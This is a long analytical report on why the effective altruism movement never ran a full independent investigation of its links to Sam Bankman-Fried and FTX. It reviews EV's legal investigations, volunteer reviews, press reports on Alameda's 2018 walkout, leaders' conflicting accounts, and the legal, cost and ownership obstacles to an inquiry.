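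The boards found no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise. They blamed the lack of rules requiring her to hand the case to a colleague or setting out when she should alert the boards. She had told two board members, Ord and Ross, some of what she knew. But she told Ord as a colleague of Cotton-Barratt's and Ross as her own colleague and later manager, and the full boards heard nothing about the case until the *Time* article appeared. The boards also thought the team should have tried harder to get more information from at least one of the women.

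They considered firing or suspending members of the team but decided against it. Instead they told the team to write policies on conflicts of interest and on escalating complaints, which EV's lawyers would have to approve. In a comment on the Effective Ventures post, Wise apologised and listed what she would do differently, including contacting the woman in a later case she had heard about only from Cotton-Barratt. Another commenter compared these lessons to wishing one had bet on the winning number, and asked what could have helped the team notice the problem sooner. Wise's account gives part of an answer. On one recent difficult case, two caseworkers wrote up their proposals separately before comparing them, so that one person's friendships or blind spots would matter less.

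EV was the client in both investigations, and both relied on witnesses who wanted confidentiality. EV published one finding from the Mintz investigation and no criticism of anyone. After the Herbert Smith Freehills investigation, it published findings about two named people and a team's procedures, the sanctions it imposed, and the reasons for them. It also told readers to give its conclusions less weight than they would if they had seen the evidence. So the need to protect witnesses can't fully explain why EV released so little about FTX.

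Other differences probably mattered more. A bankruptcy estate with a claim to millions of dollars could have used any admission about FTX. The misconduct review concerned a man whose resignation was already public. EV said it published the review partly because other organisations needed to decide whether to invite him to their events, and added that its own ban would apply to its projects only until they left EV.

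Witnesses had less control over the result than the boards did. They never saw the full report and could not respond to it, though EV showed Cotton-Barratt and the community health team a draft of the public summary. In a later case at CEA, the complainant published her own account, *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (Fran, 2026). It describes harassment she experienced while on CEA's staff, two independent legal reviews and a settlement. Fran reported that the investigator in the appeal did not think managers had knowingly allowed harassment, but found that they had failed to recognise it or to take the reasonable steps to prevent it that British employment law requires. Robinson apologised to her on CEA's behalf. Lawyers can evidently find fault short of dishonesty when the law sets a standard and the client asks whether it has been met.

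### Who can be asked

EV could have asked Mintz the equivalent question about FTX. A commenter on the EA Forum, unimpressed by the single published finding, suggested that EV could have published a list of specific questions before the investigation began and committed the lawyers to answering each on a scale of confidence. The list might have included whether anyone at EV had received warnings about Bankman-Fried, whether anyone had tried to silence a critic, and whether EV had been negligent by the normal standards of charities that vet their donors. If EV had then refused to release an answer, readers could have drawn their own conclusions.

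The commenter also thought that EV's silence was a bad sign, because EV would surely have announced a finding that it had not been negligent. This argument is weaker, since a cautious lawyer might well advise a client to withhold good news too if releasing part of a report could waive privilege over the rest. But the proposal is sound, because the client has to choose its questions before it knows which answers will be embarrassing. It would have been hard to accept in November 2022, when EV did not know what claims it faced, but much easier once EV had settled.

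Mintz reported only on people at Effective Ventures (EV), and the Commission only on the trustees of EV's British charity. Their investigations were suited to questions such as whether anyone at EV knew of Bankman-Fried's crime, whether the trustees had protected EV's money and whether its rules on conflicts of interest were adequate. But people spread across several organisations and groups of friends made many of the decisions that tied the movement to him.

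In July 2022, for example, someone reportedly warned a private online group of EA leaders that Sam Bankman-Fried was under criminal investigation. EV could ask its own staff whether they had read the message and what they did next. It had no authority to question the rest of the group, and neither a law firm working for EV nor a charity regulator had any obvious reason to.

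## Reviews of the FTX connection by volunteers and individuals

Several effective altruists tried to investigate those wider questions themselves, although nobody had to answer them. They relied on what they had seen, what people chose to tell them, and what journalists and courts had made public. How much each person could establish depended mostly on which of these sources they had.

### The reform project

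In spring 2023 Julia Wise of CEA's community health team began a project on possible reforms in EA with Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy. It sounded the most official of these attempts but had the least to do with FTX. In *Project on organizational reforms in EA* (2023), Wise reported that she interviewed about twenty people in six countries about where reform would be most useful. Some had led EA organisations or sat on boards inside or outside the movement, and others knew about subjects such as whistleblowing. She also read and catalogued nearly everything posted about reform on the EA Forum in the past year. Donald compiled a long list of ideas for Open Philanthropy, and about a dozen other people joined an online workspace to discuss them.

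The three sent advice on board membership to particular organisations. They also published guidance on whistleblowing, on conflict-of-interest policies for grantmakers, and on what staff and trustees had learned at organisations whose leaders had gone badly wrong. The two large organisations that received the board advice were already reviewing their boards, so it's hard to tell whether the advice changed anything. Few other ideas seemed clearly good. Thoughtful people often disagreed about whether a reform would help or harm, and changes that almost everyone wanted, such as a wider range of funders, were harder to bring about.

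The project took about two person-months, most of them Wise's. She listed larger projects that the group wanted to see but couldn't take on: more capacity to investigate people or organisations that might be doing something shady, shared risk management across the movement, better legal and personnel advice for small organisations, and a comprehensive investigation of FTX's links with EA. As far as the three knew, nobody was conducting that investigation. Wise came to think that the group's original name, "EA reform taskforce", was a mistake because it made the work sound more official and comprehensive than it was.

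Wise worked for CEA, Donald worked for CEA's main funder, and a law firm's review of how Wise's team had handled complaints about Owen Cotton-Barratt was still unpublished. Their jobs probably helped them get interviews, but would also have made it awkward to ask what CEA or Open Philanthropy had known about Bankman-Fried. Wise's summary doesn't suggest that they asked. When a reader wondered whether a different group would have chosen different reforms, Wise agreed that it would. The main disagreement she remembered was that Gooen tended to want more centralisation and she wanted less, perhaps because he had worked at small organisations and she at a larger one.

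The most concrete information about FTX was in the comments. A reader asked whether influential people had known about FTX's penthouse, which cost tens of millions of dollars, and whether it had worried them. Gooen replied that it hadn't really been a secret, and that he had found it odd but only a minor warning sign by the standards of startups. This was one person's recollection, but it directly answered the kind of question the project could have asked all twenty interviewees.

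### How EA might have contributed to the fraud

In April 2024, after Bankman-Fried's sentencing, an anonymous effective altruist posted a review on the EA Forum that they had written in November 2022 from public information. The review covers only how EA might have contributed indirectly to his financial crimes, leaving out the lost donations, the bankruptcy and the harm to EA's reputation.

The author began with the decision in mid-2022 to send customers' money to Alameda, then went through the history in order. The stages were Bankman-Fried's choice to earn to give, the founding of Alameda and then FTX, his family's political donations, the launch of the FTX Foundation and its Future Fund, his emergence as a public face of EA, and the lack of a trusted channel for whistleblowers. For each stage, the author proposed to establish what effective altruists had done, describe how it could have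 helped the fraud, judge how much it did help, and recommend a change.

The author thought the launch of the foundation mattered most. Beckstead became its chief executive in November 2021, and other effective altruists joined him. The author suggested that the foundation laundered Bankman-Fried's reputation. Effective altruists had some claim to moral authority and to competence in giving money away, and by running the foundation they lent him both. Favourable coverage then helped him attract investors and customers. As evidence, the author cited a profile of Bankman-Fried on the website of Sequoia, an investor in FTX. The profile's writer presented him as an ethical exception in the crypto industry and said he would trust him with his money. The author also cited messages from a Morgan Stanley banker who was trying to interest Elon Musk in an investment from Bankman-Fried and sent Musk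 an article that mentioned EA.

The author then gave reasons to think the effect was limited. Investors and customers mainly wanted to make money. Bankman-Fried's political donations had already brought him good publicity, and those donations were what the banker stressed to Musk. If effective altruists had turned him down, he would have found someone else to give his money away. The author concluded that EA's contribution to his reputation was small but probably real.

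They recommended that anyone planning to run a large donor's foundation should first look into the donor's industry, company and character, and consult more widely in the movement. Effective altruists were unlikely to examine FTX better than the professional investors who had missed the fraud. But they were better placed to judge Sam Bankman-Fried's character, because the movement had known him for about a decade and some of its members had seen his first company break apart.

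This is a good way to organise a review, and the author was careful not to exaggerate. The estimates are the weak part. Nobody had asked FTX's customers or investors why they trusted it, and the author didn't know what checks Beckstead had made before taking the job, so "small" is an informed guess. The author offered no mechanism for the founding of FTX, expecting lawsuits to reveal more. A criminal trial and a great deal of reporting followed before the author posted the review, but they made only cosmetic changes to their draft.

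Ryan Carey, whose questions from November 2022 the author had quoted, believed EA had contributed much more. In a comment on MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), he argued that the movement had supplied FTX with leaders, early money, favourable publicity and an ideology. As evidence of the ideology, he noted that Bankman-Fried had argued years earlier that stealing was not wrong in principle. Carey added that effective altruists were about a millionth of the world's population but had committed more than a tenth of the largest financial frauds in history. That comparison depends heavily on FTX, so it can't show whether the movement was dangerous or unlucky. His point about ideology is harder to dismiss, though neither he nor the anonymous author could know what Bankman-Fried was thinking in June 2022.

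### What journalists found out about 2018

Journalists learned far more than any volunteer about who had warned whom, because former Alameda employees talked to them and showed them documents. Most did so anonymously because they feared for their careers or did not want to be drawn into the criminal case.

Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA, founded Alameda in late 2017 as an EA project. Most of the early staff were effective altruists who wanted to make money to give away. According to Semafor's *Charity-linked money launched Sam Bankman-Fried's empire* (2022), two donors to EA causes, Luke Ding and Jaan Tallinn, lent the firm $6 million and $110 million in cryptocurrency at 43% interest. Alameda soon lost track of millions of dollars. In March 2018 Ding told Bankman-Fried that he and Tallinn wanted most of their money back. Tallinn told Semafor, in which Bankman-Fried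 was an investor, that he had never heard of any mismanagement and had recalled his loan because Bankman-Fried seemed to have found other financing.

In early April four executives met Bankman-Fried and offered to buy him out if he resigned. A document they had prepared for the meeting accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and lying for his own gain. He refused, and the four resigned along with about half of the firm's thirty employees. Mac Aulay later wrote on Twitter that she and others had left partly over risk management and business ethics. *Time* made the document's contents public in March 2023 in *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*. The walkout is well established, and the document is good evidence of what his colleagues believed at the time, though no court has ruled on their accusations.

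There is more dispute about what the movement's leaders heard of this. Four people with knowledge of the conversations told *Time* that Mac Aulay and others had warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, later co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, in the weeks before the confrontation and in the months after it. Mac Aulay's concerns reportedly included Bankman-Fried's dishonesty, his manoeuvring to own the whole company after promising otherwise, and his inappropriate relationships with subordinates. *Time* also read an email in which someone said they had raised doubts about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness with MacAskill, who had dismissed them as "rumor".

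None of these sources claimed to have warned anyone about a specific crime or to have foreseen the fraud, which prosecutors said began in 2019. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer *Time*'s detailed questions, citing the investigation that EV had commissioned, and Karnofsky did not reply. If the reports are right, they weaken the April 2024 review's recommendation of a trusted place to report misconduct, which its author thought might have exposed the fraud months earlier. In 2018 the people who had seen Bankman-Fried's conduct reported it to the movement's most senior figures, and he remained on CEA's board for another year.

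### Where the accounts conflict

*We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, by AnonymousEAForumAccount (July 2024), compares the press reports with EA leaders' later statements and identifies four important discrepancies. AnonymousEAForumAccount had no interviews or documents of their own, and didn't think that anyone in EA should have anticipated the fraud.

| Matter | Undisputed | Reported | Leaders' replies |
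|---|---|---|---|
| What leaders heard about Alameda | About half the staff left in 2018 | *Time*: several people warned three leaders about Bankman-Fried's ethics | MacAskill recalls complaints about recklessness and poor management; Karnofsky recalls reasons for concern about integrity |
| Whether MacAskill threatened Mac Aulay | They had a tense conversation | *Time*: a friend of hers says he "basically threatened" her | MacAskill says he didn't mean to intimidate her and that they were discussing something else |
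| Whether CEA investigated Bankman-Fried | He left its US board in 2019 | Semafor: trustees considered allegations in 2018; *Time*: CEA held an internal investigation in 2019 | MacAskill describes a change of board and mentions no investigation; CEA did not comment |
| Whether leaders ignored a warning in July 2022 | No leader had publicly denied, by July 2024, that someone posted it | The *New Yorker*: the message drew little response | MacAskill doesn't recall seeing it |

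The accounts of Alameda could overlap more than they seem to. AnonymousEAForumAccount thought MacAskill's statements were probably true but might be misleading, because he had not claimed that he never heard ethical complaints. Karnofsky gave the most useful account. He said that he had heard from some of those who left, and that he could see why one might have imagined "low-integrity behavior", though nothing had led him to expect what happened. He found some of this regrettable in hindsight. So one of the three men has partly confirmed the report, which makes it harder to believe that MacAskill heard only about bad management, although different people may have told them different things.

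The accounts are harder to reconcile on the timing and the relationships. MacAskill said that he heard about the dispute only afterwards, while *Time*'s sources said that people had warned him beforehand. In *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (Greenberg, 2024), a podcast interview, MacAskill placed the dispute in 2017, a year too early. That slip doesn't show that he was wrong about the order of events, but emails from the time would be better evidence than his memory. He also said that he had heard of only one relationship between Bankman-Fried and someone at Alameda, in mid-2022, and had not heard that it was a bad one. *Time*'s sources said that people had told him repeatedly about inappropriate relationships years earlier, which he may have forgotten if they are right.

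The evidence about the alleged threat is second-hand on both sides. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, was with Mac Aulay in Stockholm airport in late 2018 while Mac Aulay spoke to MacAskill on the phone. Bouscal said that MacAskill had basically taken Bankman-Fried's side. *Time* disclosed that Bouscal and Mac Aulay had once dated and were still close friends. MacAskill told Greenberg that he had contacted the person concerned after reading the article and that they didn't think he had meant to intimidate them. Mac Aulay could settle much of this with a short statement, and AnonymousEAForumAccount asked whether she agreed with MacAskill's description.

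The evidence of an investigation by CEA is thin. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) relied on one person when it reported that the trustees had considered allegations and taken no action. Semafor wrote in December that it had previously reported that Alameda employees asked the board to help remove Bankman-Fried, and that MacAskill and others backed him instead, but the November article doesn't contain those details. *Time* also relied on one person for its report of an investigation in 2019, partly by MacAskill. AnonymousEAForumAccount suggested that the two outlets might be describing the same event and that one had the wrong year.

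In a footnote that AnonymousEAForumAccount quoted, MacAskill confirmed part of the story. He wrote that after the dispute he had asked an investor whether Bankman-Fried should leave the board, and the investor saw no need. A CEA employee later suggested that Bankman-Fried should leave, partly because CEA now employed unhappy former Alameda staff. He agreed to step down in mid-2019, when CEA began to reform the board. So at least two people at CEA considered removing him. Board minutes, if they exist, would probably show whether anyone also held a formal investigation.

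AnonymousEAForumAccount quoted the *New Yorker* on the July 2022 warning to EA leaders about a criminal investigation of Bankman-Fried. The sender posted the warning in a private Slack group and was mainly worried about publicity, writing that there was "some chance SBF's reputation gets much, much worse". One participant said that people mostly replied by thanking the sender for raising it, and could not imagine that the message had gone unnoticed.

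The warning looks extraordinary now, but readers at the time saw an unproven claim about a secret investigation. It would have been sensible to ask the sender how they knew and to tell whoever was responsible for accepting FTX's money. Somebody may have done this. By July 2024, no leader had publicly explained who read the message or what happened next, even though both investigations involving EV had ended.

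### What participants added

Those who had been there were best placed to fill these gaps, and some wrote early and briefly. Days after the collapse, Kerry Vaughan accused the movement's leaders on Twitter of covering up Bankman-Fried's earlier misconduct. In a comment on *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, by Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, he clarified that he was not accusing leaders of having known about fraud while they worked at the fund. His account was second-hand, based on what friends had experienced at Alameda in its first months.

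In *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article* (2023), Ben West wrote that he was among the employees who quit Alameda in early 2018, and that he had considered the company a failure. Having quit, he had no obvious reason to excuse those who stayed loyal to Bankman-Fried. MacAskill also told Greenberg that he had come away thinking Alameda was a folly that would probably fall apart. This helps to explain why nobody followed up the warnings. People who expected the company to collapse had little reason to warn others about its founder, and once it had made him a billionaire, the warnings seemed mistaken.

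AnonymousEAForumAccount singled out West and Nate Soares of MIRI for sharing valuable information. Soares and Karnofsky had acknowledged fairly soon after FTX's collapse that they had heard about the Alameda dispute, while MacAskill did not do so publicly until April 2024.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist writer who knew Bankman-Fried, reviewed *Going Infinite*, Michael Lewis's book about him. Mowshowitz wrote that Bankman-Fried told him in 2017, while leaving a trading job at Jane Street, that he was going to run CEA or help to run it. According to the book, Bankman-Fried was already planning to make a billion dollars trading crypto. His brief job at CEA may therefore have been a cover story. It is still unclear whether anyone at CEA knew of his plans.

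MacAskill had much more to tell than any of them. He admitted in *A personal statement on FTX*, published soon after the collapse, that he had probably been wrong to regard worries about the misuse of EA ideas as speculative. He then said little for over a year, and later explained in *Personal reflections on FTX* that his own lawyers had opposed his speaking. He had a post ready by March 2023, but Mintz feared that it could influence other witnesses and, as MacAskill remembered it, came close to threatening to resign if he published. EV followed Mintz's advice but couldn't share it with MacAskill. Mintz's concern was reasonable, but the public didn't learn most of what MacAskill knew until 2024, six years after the events at Alameda.

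When MacAskill did speak, in podcast interviews with Sam Harris and Spencer Greenberg, the interviewer largely determined what he discussed. According to a listener's recap under AnonymousTurtle's *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF & EA* (2024), Harris and MacAskill agreed that the collapse had not lowered their opinion of EA's principles. Another listener complained that MacAskill had not mentioned the early warnings. MacAskill replied that Harris had chosen the topics and that he would discuss the warnings with Greenberg, which he did.

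MacAskill's most important new claim in the Greenberg interview was that many of Bankman-Fried's early critics had changed their minds by 2022. He said that some former Alameda employees were trading on FTX, that one kept most of his life savings there, and that an investor who had been caught up in the dispute wrote to congratulate Beckstead on his job at the foundation. According to MacAskill, these people thought either that they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had matured. Mac Aulay's statement gives this limited support, since she wrote that her group had recently begun trading on FTX in small amounts. If MacAskill is right, the leaders who trusted Bankman-Fried in 2022 had better reasons than the 2018 warnings alone would suggest. But he named none of these people, so outsiders cannot easily check his account with them.

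MacAskill also said that he had met Bankman-Fried one-on-one perhaps half a dozen times by the end, and that they had never spent time together as friends. *Time* had quoted an invitation to his 2022 book launch dinner in which he called Bankman-Fried "my friend". When Musk was buying Twitter that year, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" People use the word "friend" loosely in invitations, so MacAskill may not have known him well. The message to Musk, which became public through a lawsuit, is better evidence than any later recollection of how willing MacAskill was at the time to stake his own reputation on Bankman-Fried.

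### Evidence that stayed private

Volunteers can settle some questions from public sources, such as roughly how much Bankman-Fried had given 80,000 Hours. Tax records confirmed the year he left CEA's board, and several people described the 2018 walkout. But public sources don't show who opened a Slack message, what Beckstead checked before joining the foundation or what CEA's trustees decided in a meeting. Slack histories, notes and minutes might show this if they survive, but volunteers can only ask for them.

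People who know the answers are also wary of giving them in public. AnonymousEAForumAccount said someone better informed had told them there were more serious problems than the ones they described, but they couldn't tell readers what those were.

A former member of EV's board commented on the same post that they could help answer several of its open questions, but doubted the answers would be very surprising. They hesitated because they didn't want to stir up drama for other people, and because they had learned some of what they knew as a trustee and weren't sure it was theirs to share. When another commenter urged them to be more open, they said they would prefer to tell an investigator, who could decide what to publish. If nobody took on that job, they would probably say something themselves.

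## Why no community-wide FTX investigation was carried out

Members of the movement began asking for an investigation shortly after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The former trustee was waiting for an investigator, but nobody had appointed one. In April 2024, several people close to the events explained why there still hadn't been an investigation. Some of the obstacles they described have since gone away, but others remain. People also disagreed about whether an inquiry would find anything worth knowing.

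### The calls for an inquiry

In November 2022 a lawyer in the movement proposed on the EA Forum that organisations such as CEA, Open Philanthropy and the research group Rethink Priorities hire an investigator with no connection to EA. The investigator would try to find out whether senior people there had known of the fraud, and anyone with relevant information could contact the investigator, probably in confidence. The lawyer wanted this done quickly because delay would give anyone who had known time to hide evidence or spread a more flattering story.

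The proposal contained no accusations. Its author still trusted every well-known figure outside FTX, but pointed out that small doubts about many people add up. If each of the hundred most influential people in the movement had a one in a thousand chance of having known, there was roughly a 10% chance that at least one of them did. The one in a thousand was only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that each person's chance of having known was independent of the others'. People who share a secret usually know each other, which would lower the 10% figure.

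Several readers thought that asking who had known about the fraud was the wrong question, because Bankman-Fried had every reason to keep the crime within a small circle. They wanted to know how the movement had come to depend on, and praise, a man whose business had so many warning signs. The lawyer largely agreed, and came to think that an outsider should establish the facts and effective altruists should decide what to do about them. Mintz later investigated for EV whether anyone there had known and found no evidence that they had, but nobody investigated the wider question.

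Rebecca Kagan resigned from the board of EV's American charity in 2023. EV announced in *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* that she disagreed with the boards' strategy and approach over the previous few months, and said it would welcome her plan to say more in public. She then said little for a year. She explained in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* on 3 April 2024 that she had dropped the plan because speaking out was very hard on her and she didn't think it would change anything.

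Kagan now wrote that the movement had made extensive and significant mistakes over FTX and had not addressed them. She said some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person, tied the community to his company and then shown no interest in reform or investigation. She asked for an external investigation with public findings, and for clarity about who, if anyone, leads EA and what they are responsible for. She named nobody and gave no particulars, and a commenter called JWS asked which mistakes she meant and which board members she had disagreed with. Kagan had been a trustee during the crisis, so her statement is good evidence that an inquiry would have had something to examine.

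Rob Bensinger, who knew her statement was coming, posted *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* at about the same time. He asked whether anyone was being paid to find out how EA had handled Bankman-Fried. CEA staff, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone and a former EV trustee all confirmed that nobody had done such an investigation or was planning one. In a comment under Kagan's post, Bensinger contrasted the lack of an investigation with the hundreds of hours the movement had happily spent on criticism contests.

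In late July 2024, AnonymousEAForumAccount made the same demand in *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, and complained that no leader or organisation had yet set out the facts of Bankman-Fried's relationship with the movement.

### Whom to ask, and about what

The fullest explanation of the delay is a second-hand summary that Bensinger posted on 4 April, after speaking to someone who had been involved in EA's response to the collapse. He vouched for the person's honesty but did not name them, and most of their information was about a year old. JWS asked why this person didn't want to share their thoughts publicly, and whether they feared retaliation. Nobody answered in public, so the reasons there was no inquiry are hard to check.

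The first problem Bensinger's source raised was scope. Fair and thorough investigations of sensitive matters are hard, particularly for someone who starts out knowing little about the people involved, and they get harder when the subject is vague and the witnesses belong to several organisations. An employer can tell its staff to answer an investigator's questions and hand over their work emails, but Open Philanthropy couldn't require this of CEA's staff or a former Alameda trader.

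In the comments on *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, Michael_PJ, who opposed an inquiry, objected that Bensinger kept writing that "EA" should investigate, and asked who exactly should do it and whom they should investigate. Another commenter, Jason, replied that good investigations often begin with a list of questions and an idea of where to look, and only later work out whose conduct matters. Jason argued that requiring every critic to name suspects would silence people without inside knowledge and encourage the rest to publish accusations they couldn't support.

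Michael_PJ conceded much of this and said it would be enough to propose that CEA investigate whether EV's staff had known certain things. They still wanted people who called for an inquiry to consider its cost and what else the money could do, because it is easy to assume that "EA" will pay.

Jason had also identified a harder part of the problem, which was that whoever ran an inquiry would need either enough standing for nearly everyone to trust them or the support of funders who could impose consequences on people who refused to cooperate. In 2024 Open Philanthropy was the only funder that plainly had that much influence. Its former co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was one of the three men whom former Alameda staff were said to have warned about Bankman-Fried, so an investigator would have to question the organisation best able to make people talk.

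The November 2022 proposal had run into the same difficulty. A board member of Rethink Priorities pointed out that nearly all the organisations on the lawyer's list depended on Open Philanthropy funding, and suggested that Longview or Jaan Tallinn might help instead, as the least dependent funders. But Longview had taken money from the FTX Future Fund, and Tallinn had been an early lender to Alameda. By late 2022 it was hard to find a funder who was interested in the movement and had no connection to Bankman-Fried.

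Bensinger's source also thought professional investigators such as law firms were poorly suited to the job. A commenter in the same thread agreed, because lawyers would naturally ask whether people had reasonably limited their legal exposure. The commenter thought most of the possible mistakes were matters of judgement, such as how much weight to give a colleague's complaint, and would rather have left those to sensible effective altruists who had been far from the events. But if critics were questioning the whole movement, the commenter wasn't sure any insider would be appropriate.

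### Advice to stay silent

Lawyers generally advised people strongly not to discuss FTX at all, which was sensible advice even for clients who had done nothing wrong. If a grant officer wrote an honest post saying she once heard that Bankman-Fried had misled his colleagues, lawyers for the bankruptcy estate or for customers who lost money would have a public admission that she had doubts. The post might give them a reason to sue her, or help a weak claim survive the early stage at which a judge would otherwise dismiss it. Even if she won, she would have spent months producing documents and paying her own lawyer.

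Such lawsuits were a real possibility. A commenter on *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* noted that Nick Beckstead, who had run the Future Fund, was in litigation with the Alameda estate until shortly before the discussion, and thought anyone who had worked at the fund could reasonably fear the same. The risk to others was harder to judge. The commenter guessed that someone who had praised Bankman-Fried as frugal while knowing he wasn't would be fairly safe unless they had specifically promoted FTX. A claim would be stronger if a customer had relied on the praise when opening an account, or if the speaker's employer had taken Bankman-Fried's money.

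The commenter was less forgiving of organisations, because charities exist to serve the public and can manage legal risk better than their staff can. They also suggested that organisations could make speaking less risky by releasing former trustees from any duty of silence and promising not to sue members for libel over what they said about FTX.

Somebody else proposed a fund to compensate innocent people for the cost of being sued. The commenter preferred an unconditional promise to pay speakers' legal fees. Plaintiffs with poor cases often win settlements because the defendant can't afford to fight, so covering the defendant's fees makes suing much less attractive. The promise should not cover court-awarded damages, since the plaintiff could then collect from a rich backer. This was the most practical suggestion in the discussion, and it would have cost little if it had worked, because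 it would have deterred most of the lawsuits it insured against.

Effective Ventures' board also barred some people from speaking publicly during the Mintz investigation, including MacAskill, whose testimony any wider inquiry would have needed. This didn't necessarily forbid them to speak to a second investigator, but a cautious board would probably have objected to that too. The restriction lapsed when Mintz finished in 2023, so it explains the delay until then but not why no wider inquiry followed.

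On 15 April 2024 Bensinger reported a further reason, from a CEA employee. The Charity Commission's inquiry into EV's British charity was still open, and the employee thought there was at least some chance that the regulator would do something drastic, such as taking over the body that legally housed CEA and 80,000 Hours. If CEA's staff wrote something self-critical for effective altruists, who hold themselves to high standards, the Commission might take it as an admission of something far worse. Checking every sentence for that risk would make honest reflection difficult.

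Bensinger found this account persuasive enough that the delay no longer seemed mysterious to him, but he suspected that EV and CEA were underestimating the harm done by their silence. He thought a delay of a few months might make sense, and so might each extension, until years had passed. Habryka thought CEA could simply have urged someone else to investigate. Bensinger then added that he had heard the account might be wrong or incomplete, and that he would look into it.

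Jason agreed with the employee that legal privilege was unlikely to cover a third party's inquiry, so the Commission might be able to obtain anything EV UK told the investigators. But Jason argued that this didn't prevent an inquiry into everyone else, especially outside Britain, and that most people would run from a charity that kept quiet out of fear of its regulator. Michael_PJ replied that in this case they trusted EV more than the Commission. David Mathers, another commenter, also trusted EV more on many subjects, but not on whether EV had behaved badly over Bankman-Fried, because EV had its own reputation to protect.

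Five weeks later the Commission closed its inquiry without finding improper conduct by the trustees. Jason had worried that by the time EV could speak freely, it would be far into dismantling itself and would give its closure as the reason for doing nothing. The legal obstacle was now gone, but EV, the organisation most directly concerned, was breaking up and would soon have little reason to remove the other obstacles.

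### Promises and subpoenas

Some of the relevant conversations took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not reveal who said it or who was there. An investigator would need both facts to find out which leaders heard a warning. The participants could release one another from the rule, but someone would have to find and persuade them all, and one refusal might keep a name out of the report.

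Witnesses speak more freely when promised confidentiality, but a private investigator also could not have guaranteed it, because a subpoena (a legal order to testify or hand over documents) can override such a promise. In early 2023, criminal charges were pending and the bankruptcy estate was looking for money to recover, so candid interviews with people who had known Bankman-Fried for years would have been an obvious target for subpoenas. Hiring a law firm gives some protection through legal privilege, but it also gives the client a reason to publish almost nothing, as EV's investigation showed.

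Aviation has dealt with a similar problem by law. Under the international rules on air accidents, investigators work only to prevent further accidents and do not apportion blame or liability. In the United States, a federal statute forbids the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report, including the Board's analysis and finding of probable cause, as evidence in a civil suit for damages from the accident. This lets the Board say plainly what went wrong without its opinion being used in court to decide who pays. People can still be sued over an accident, and lawyers may use the investigators' factual reports and question the airline and its mechanics themselves.

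Nobody could offer that to effective altruists. Congress also gave the Board the power to demand evidence, a permanent staff and a duty to investigate. A volunteer inquiry could copy only the Board's practices. It could announce in advance that it would explain decisions without ranking people by blame, keep as few identifying notes as possible and publish its conclusions without names. Bensinger was open to something like this, including redacting some names and events to protect the innocent. But readers who wanted to know which leaders to stop trusting would not find out.

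### What it would have cost

A commenter on Bensinger's post guessed that a broad investigation, running from Bankman-Fried's student days to the damage done to EA's reputation, would take perhaps 100 interviews and one person-year of work.

A person-year is about 1,800 working hours. If each interview takes five hours to prepare, hold and write up, a hundred interviews take 500 hours, which leaves 1,300 for reading documents, comparing accounts and writing. A salaried investigator might cost an employer $200,000 for the year, while a law firm charging an average of $600 an hour would cost nearly $1.1 million. If a quarter of the witnesses each paid a lawyer $600 an hour for ten hours of advice before they spoke, that would add $150,000. On these assumptions, the inquiry would cost between about $350,000 and $1.2 million.

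That range fits the little evidence available. EV spent more than $750,000 on Mintz's investigation, which involved interviews with dozens of people, and on related legal work. A commenter under *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* thought a proper external investigation could easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even the upper figure is less than a twentieth of the $26.8 million that EV returned to the FTX estate.

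The cost would still have been large for any one charity. The same commenter thought a charity should make sure its donors agreed to spend money this way, and was unsure whether enough people would give to a fundraiser for it. When another person suggested a community-wide vote on the question, someone replied that it's easy to vote for something you don't have to pay for.

Time was scarcer than money at first. Bensinger's source said that most of the people involved were already unusually busy. EV's leaders were dealing with a regulator, the bankruptcy estate and their own lawyers, so it's understandable that they didn't start another project. This excuse gets weaker each year, though new ones can arise. When Kagan's post appeared, Robinson had been head of CEA for about six weeks and was starting a six-week break after a year of running EV's American charity. He replied that he took the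 concerns seriously but wanted to wait until he could discuss them thoroughly. Habryka pointed out that Robinson had just discussed them in the *Washington Post*.

### No owner

By the summer of 2024, EV's restriction on speaking had ended, a court had sentenced Bankman-Fried and the Charity Commission had finished its inquiry. The vague scope, the old promises and the cost remained, but someone determined could have worked around them. The commenter who estimated that an investigation would take a person-year of work offered a simpler explanation, that nobody thought it was their job. Whoever took it on would also seem to speak for the entire movement while criticising its most powerful people.

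Most people who wanted an inquiry wanted someone else to run it. Kagan thought CEA was the logical organisation to do so, and suggested Open Philanthropy staff and leaders of other organisations as alternatives, but said she wasn't planning to work on it herself. When Bensinger wrote that Julia Wise had been calling for an inquiry, she corrected him, saying she had only listed it as a possible project.

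People disagreed about why leaders had not set up an investigation. Bensinger's source thought many of them believed they already knew what had happened and that it wasn't very interesting, so they saw little point in struggling to set up an inquiry only to learn the same thing. The source thought protecting reputations had little to do with it. Habryka thought reputation did matter. He believed leaders feared the damage a poor investigation would do, and so set the standard so high that nobody would attempt one.

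Gooen, who stressed that he was guessing, thought an inquiry would have amounted to the few people at the top of EA investigating one another and writing it up for everyone else. He thought they already felt they understood the problem and, because they funded the community, didn't depend much on its trust.

All three explanations could be true of different people, but Gooen's explains the most. Companies investigate their scandals when shareholders, regulators or courts can punish them for not doing so, but members who were dissatisfied with EA's leaders could do little except write a post or leave. The silence was so bad for trust partly because leaders who were merely busy and a little bored by the subject would have behaved in much the same way as leaders with something to hide.

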